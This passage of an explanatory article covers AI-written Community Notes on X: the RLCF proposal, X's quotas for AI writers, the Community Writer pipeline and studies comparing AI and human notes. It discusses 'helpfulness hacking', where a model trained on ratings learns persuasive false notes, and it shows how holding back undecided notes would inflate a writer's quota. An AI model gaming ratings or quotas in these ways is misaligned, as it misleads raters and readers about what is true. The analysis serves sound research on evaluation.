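A language model in training writes far more drafts than people could rate, so RLCF needs a reward model to stand in for the raters. Li and colleagues suggest that the reward model read a post and a draft note and predict how several types of user would rate the note, rather than predict its helpfulness score directly. A program would then combine these predictions to estimate the note's helpfulness score, and training would make the language model more likely to write high-scoring notes.

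Suppose there are two types of rater, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the baseline is 0.3. The reward model predicts that the first draft will get a rating of 0.9 from one type and 0.3 from the other, while the second draft will get 0.7 from both. The expected helpfulness score is the midpoint of the two predictions minus the baseline, which gives 0.30 for the first draft and 0.40 for the second, so training would favour the second draft.

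Predicting individual ratings also gives the reward model more to learn from, because X has far more ratings than notes and most notes remain undecided.

Li and colleagues did not test the method, and they expect it to have problems. Their main worry is that a model trained to maximise the helpfulness score could learn to write false notes that are persuasive and seem neutral. They call this "helpfulness hacking", and it is the same problem as the reward hacking in chat assistants. For example, an accurate but plain note might get an average rating of 0.7 from each side. A polished false note might get 0.9 from the 80% of raters on each side who don't open its sources and 0 from the 20% who do. It would average 0.72 on both sides, so its helpfulness score would be 0.42, compared with 0.40 for the accurate note. Bridging doesn't prevent this, because both sides make the same mistake.

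A model could also settle on one bland style that offends nobody. To prevent this, Li and colleagues suggest giving some reward for notes that are new in style or research approach. They also warn that AI writers could produce more notes than volunteers can rate, and that people might stop writing notes if machines seem to have taken over. Their suggestions for helping raters include grouping near-identical notes and having two AI systems argue for and against a note.

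### How X admits and limits AI writers

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025, through an interface open to outside developers. A developer's program can fetch posts, test a draft, submit or delete a note, and read the ratings its notes receive. Contributors see these notes labeled as AI-generated, and the usual algorithm scores them.

According to Miller and colleagues, X checks a new AI writer's 50 most recent test notes before contributors can rate any of its work. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. Finally, X scores the notes with ClaimOpinion, a small language model it trained on past rating tags and note outcomes. The model predicts whether people will find a note helpful for addressing the post's claims without adding opinions. At least 30% of the test notes must score above the level that 80% of past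 Helpful notes exceed, and no more than 30% may score below the level that 95% exceed. None of these checks directly tests whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 32 went on to publish notes.

A quota then limits how many notes each writer can submit. It depends on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all counted notes

X calculates a writer's hit rate for the past 14 days and for their last 100 notes, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so a writer isn't penalised for choosing a post that few people saw. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, 15% allows 200, and 20% or more allows 500. The limit rises linearly between these points.

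Suppose a writer has 1,400 counted notes from the past 14 days, of which 210 are Helpful, 28 are Not Helpful and 1,162 are undecided. Its hit rate is (210 − 28) / 1,400, or 13%, so its limit is 50 + 3,000 × (0.13 − 0.10) = 140 notes a day. If it had held back 350 of the notes that ended up undecided, its hit rate would be 182 / 1,050, or 17.3%, and its limit would more than double to 340.

The system holds AI writers to a much higher standard than the average human record. In June 2026, that record gave a hit rate of 1.4% (10.4% Helpful minus 9.0% Not Helpful), which would normally limit an AI writer to five notes a day. Other rules slow down writers whose results suddenly get worse. For instance, if eight of a writer's last ten decided notes are Not Helpful, its limit drops to two a day.

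The quota gives developers a strong reason to raise their hit rate, though it doesn't train a model by itself. It has no separate term for accuracy, so an accurate note that divides its raters and stays undecided lowers the hit rate as much as a poor note that stays undecided.

Users also influence which posts AI writers work on. The smallest of X's four feeds contains about 430 posts a day, all of them posts for which several users have requested a note. The largest contains about 24,400 a day, and a post can enter it after a single indirect signal, such as someone asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. Posts reach the largest feed sooner, but a smaller share of them need a note. X opens the larger feeds only to writers with a good enough record.

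### How the Community Writer works

The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built at SpaceXAI, where the Community Notes team works. It uses the same public interface as other AI writers and must meet the same quota. The team has released its code.

The process begins with the Notable Post Model, a small neural network that estimates whether a post will get a Helpful note. The team trained it on earlier posts from the feeds, labelled by whether any writer's note on them had become Helpful. Its inputs include the post's text, how many people have viewed or shared it, and how earlier notes on the same author's posts turned out. The team records these inputs whenever a post appears in a feed, so the model trains only on information available at the time.

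Two language models then research the post and draft notes. Grok 4.20 follows detailed instructions on what makes a good note. CN Grok is a custom version that the team trained further on Community Notes data, including what people had found helpful, so it needs only a short prompt. Both can search the web and X, look at images, and decline to write a note. Each can produce up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion selects the best one from each.

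The surviving drafts go through three filters, which the team calls rejectors:

- The Helpfulness Rejector is another custom Grok model, trained to predict whether a note will become Helpful. It is more lenient with posts for which many users want a note.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 most recent Helpful notes and 100 recent notes that contributors rejected or that it deleted because of their ratings.
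- The Screenshot Rejector checks drafts about images and videos against screenshots of the cited pages. If a note claims that a video is old, for example, the source must show the same video.

In June 2026, the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. The Notable Post Model kept 116,649 of them, the language models wrote drafts for 76,787, and the Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981. Notes on 946 of these posts reached Helpful status. But the Notable Post Model also removed about a quarter of the posts in the feed that had Helpful notes written by people.

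After a note is submitted, the Deletion Model, a simple statistical model, checks its ratings every minute. It counts the ratings and tags from each of three viewpoint groups and estimates whether the note will become Helpful. The team trained it on snapshots of the first 30 ratings of past notes so that it could make estimates from incomplete evidence. It can delete a note after three ratings if its confidence is very high. This saves volunteers' time, but it also gives the earliest raters considerable power, because a note can be deleted before it has the ten or so ratings it needs for Helpful status.

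The Community Writer can draft a revision if a note is still undecided after one hour, and again after three hours. A fourth rejector checks that the new version differs enough from the old one to be worth rating. The Community Writer can also return to a new post after 45 minutes if it hadn't published a note on it. Users may have suggested sources by then.

### Which parts learn by reinforcement?

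The Community Writer uses ratings in several ways, and most of them aren't reinforcement learning.

| Part | Feedback it uses | What the feedback changes |
|---|---|---|
| CN Grok | What people found helpful in the past | The writer's own weights, by an unspecified training method |
| Notable Post Model | Which posts received Helpful notes | The choice of posts |
| ClaimOpinion and Helpfulness Rejector | Past ratings and note outcomes | The choice of drafts |
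| Recent Context Rejector | Recent outcomes placed in its prompt | The choice of drafts, without retraining |
| Deletion Model | Ratings of the current note | Whether the note stays up |
| Revisions | Time, new user activity and the note's status | The text of one note, without retraining |

Only CN Grok could be an example of RLCF. Miller and colleagues describe its training as "post-training", which can mean reinforcement learning or simpler methods, such as imitating notes that reached Helpful status. They don't mention a reward calculated from the predicted ratings of different types of user, so it is unclear whether anyone has put the 2025 proposal into practice.

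Selecting drafts by their predicted ratings can have some of the same effects as reinforcement learning. A system that writes many drafts and publishes only those for which a model predicts high ratings will favour drafts whose ratings the model overestimates. Meta's team for AI characters used predicted thumbs ratings in the same way.

X's terms forbid using its interfaces or content to train a foundation or frontier model, so outside developers may not be able to copy CN Grok's training. They can still use ratings to improve their prompts and filters.

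### What the Community Writer achieved

Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, while receiving 22% of all ratings. It therefore used about a quarter as many ratings per Helpful note as all other writers combined. On posts where both it and another writer had proposed a note that remained up, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time.

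Miller and colleagues run Community Notes, the interface for AI writers and the Community Writer, so they were evaluating their own work, but X publishes the underlying notes and ratings. Some of the comparisons make the Community Writer look better than it is, because deleting a note early stops it from using more ratings or becoming Not Helpful. The researchers partly correct for this by also counting deleted notes as low quality, but they don't account for differences in the writers' costs or in which feeds they used.

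They also describe AI notes as an addition to what people write. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had no note proposed by a person. They take this as a sign that people had seen the AI note and were satisfied, but some people may never have seen the post, or may have decided that a competing note wasn't worth the effort.

The team's figures suggest that AI notes have replaced some human ones. The number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026. If the Community Writer still supplied 52% of them in September 2026, everyone else supplied 0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89 times the earlier total, a fall of 11%. The fall in human notes would be larger, because "everyone else" includes other AI writers. This estimate combines figures from different months and can't show why people wrote fewer Helpful notes, but it fits the concern that AI writers could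 discourage them.

### Two comparisons with human writers

A smaller experiment tested an AI writer that was not trained on ratings. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) used Grok-4-fast to search for evidence, GPT-5-mini to write the notes and ClaimOpinion to filter the drafts. From November 2025 to January 2026, their system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same set of posts. Both researchers had also worked with X's staff on the RLCF proposal.

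X showed 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. However, the AI writer could start only after users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, while AI notes received 22. The algorithm's penalties also hold down the scores of notes with few ratings.

Li and Bakker compared individual ratings and found that the advantage of AI notes over human notes varied with the rater's viewpoint. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters both rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher. In their main statistical model, the advantage disappears at a viewpoint score of about +0.55, and raters above that score rate AI notes lower than human notes.

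Helpfulness scores recalculated using only people who had rated every note on a post averaged 0.21 for the AI notes and 0.18 for the human notes. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference in how many notes would have become Helpful was not. When pairs of notes were compared, raters gave both the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2% of the time. Since the AI notes were labeled, these results may partly reflect what people think of AI.

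The second comparison, by the R Street Institute, is more favourable to AI writers. The institute analysed 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. X showed 18.0% of these notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes. AI notes needed 304 ratings for each note that became Helpful, compared with 908 for human notes.

The choice of posts could explain much of this gap. Li and Bakker's sample covered posts that both people and their AI writer had chosen, and about 18% of the human notes became Helpful. In R Street's data, the average was half that for human notes and the same for AI notes. People can write about any post, including those few users will see, while AI writers work from feeds of posts that users have already questioned. Li and Bakker's sample comes from only one AI writer, so it can't show exactly how much of the gap the choice of posts explains.

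Both studies found that AI writers often correct posts that don't need it. In R Street Institute's data, raters who found an AI note unhelpful marked it "not needed" 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Li and Bakker found a similar pattern, though raters gave the AI notes better marks than human notes for sources and neutral language. Their system had never trained on ratings, so good prompts and filters seem to be enough to produce notes that people rate well.

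### Notes that people and Grok revise together

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes. When one of the more successful note writers asks for a note on a post, Grok drafts it. Contributors then rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. Grok decides whether to write a new version, which contributors also rate. The suggestions change the note but not the model's weights. Punto Informatico's *Grok scrive le Community Notes, cosa significa per chi legge* reports that Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, has suggested that outside AI writers might eventually get the same kind of feedback.

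De and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the RLCF proposal, studied all 19,146 versions of Collaborative Notes that X had published by 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts. About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note. Grok adopted 38% of criticisms of sources and 31% of suggestions about wording, but only 1% of suggestions expressing a moral or personal judgement. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing the researchers could independently verify.

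The final versions of the notes had significantly higher helpfulness scores than the first drafts, although individual notes often got worse before they improved. Notes with seven or more versions improved most. Suggestions that challenged a claim were associated with a score increase of about 0.085, while suggestions from people with strongly partisan viewpoints were associated with smaller gains.

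Feedback probably helped, but the study can't show how much. Grok is more likely to replace notes with poor ratings, and some of those ratings will have been unusually low by chance. The next version would tend to score higher even if it was no better. A fairer test would compare notes revised with feedback to others that Grok revised without seeing any suggestions.

Despite the improvement, only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people. If the 1.8% is a share of individual versions, at most about 345 versions became Helpful. Even if each belonged to a different post, only 3.3% of posts would have received a Helpful Collaborative Note.

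A shortage of ratings is one likely reason. The median Collaborative Note had only five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Each revision also starts with no ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. A revision can therefore improve the text but make the note less likely to get enough ratings. De and colleagues suggest keeping some information from earlier ratings, using people who rated both versions to estimate how opinions have changed.

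The posts may also have been harder to write notes for. More than three quarters of the posts with a Collaborative Note had no other proposed note, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the method produces worse notes.

### Does a higher score still mean a more accurate note?

These evaluations mainly measure how people rate notes, and none independently checks whether the notes are accurate. No published study seems to test whether a higher helpfulness score still means greater accuracy once AI writers optimize for that score.

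Raters can mark a note as "incorrect", and in both comparisons they did so about equally often for AI and human notes. This is mildly reassuring, but it can't rule out helpfulness hacking, because raters who are convinced by a false note will rarely mark it incorrect, and some may mark a true note incorrect if they dislike its content.

The closest evidence comes from health notes written before X admitted AI writers. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 634 notes that contributors had rated Helpful and 634 rated Not Helpful. GPT-4.1 checked whether each note's evidence was relevant and whether the note represented its sources correctly, and another model then judged whether the note was helpful. Only 73% of the notes rated Helpful by contributors met the combined standard. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy.

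The other 27% of notes may not have been false. A note could fail because its evidence was irrelevant or because the last model found it unhelpful, and the models that made these decisions can be wrong. A note can also accurately represent an unreliable source. The much better result for COVID-19 vaccine notes came from a different sample and method, and neither study shows what happens when an AI writer learns to get higher ratings.

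Choosing notes by predicted ratings could make the published notes more or less accurate. Suppose an AI writer produces 1,000 drafts, of which 950 are accurate and 50 are false. If a filter passes 12% of the accurate drafts and 4% of the false ones, the writer publishes 114 accurate notes and two false ones, and the share of false notes falls from 5% to under 2%. But if the false drafts are more persuasive and 24% of them pass, the writer publishes 12 false notes, and the share rises to almost 10%. Measuring how well the filter predicts Helpful status wouldn't show which of these was happening.

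The Community Writer has some protection against this because its language models look up evidence and the Screenshot Rejector compares claims about images with the sources. But its writers and Helpfulness Rejector are versions of Grok, so they may miss the same errors. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* points out that Grok has spread false information about past events.

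Someone could also mislead raters deliberately. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, fears people could tune AI models to favour certain narratives, choose evidence selectively and exploit the rating system while appearing neutral. The quota wouldn't stop a developer who did this well, because successful notes would increase it.

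Researchers could test whether higher scores mean greater accuracy by giving fact-checkers notes from the same model before and after training on ratings. The fact-checkers would judge the notes without seeing their authors or ratings. If the trained model's notes had higher scores but contained more errors, that would be strong evidence of helpfulness hacking. The researchers would also need to include drafts that the filters rejected, to find out whether the filters remove accurate notes that people dislike.

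Even if every published note were accurate, training on past success could teach a writer to avoid subjects people disagree about. The Notable Post Model learns from posts that received Helpful notes, so a false claim that divides raters may look like a poor choice. AI writers do cover politics, and R Street Institute found that X showed 15.8% of their political notes, compared with 5.7% of political notes written by people. But the developer of an election bot reports in Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that accuracy and neutral wording don't guarantee that raters will approve a correction.

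Many false political posts still have no note. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined 189 posts that spread false claims about the American midterm elections. By 20 October 2026, only 13 had a visible note. NewsGuard chose posts that matched its own list of false claims, and its figures don't show how many of the other 176 had an accurate note still waiting for approval.
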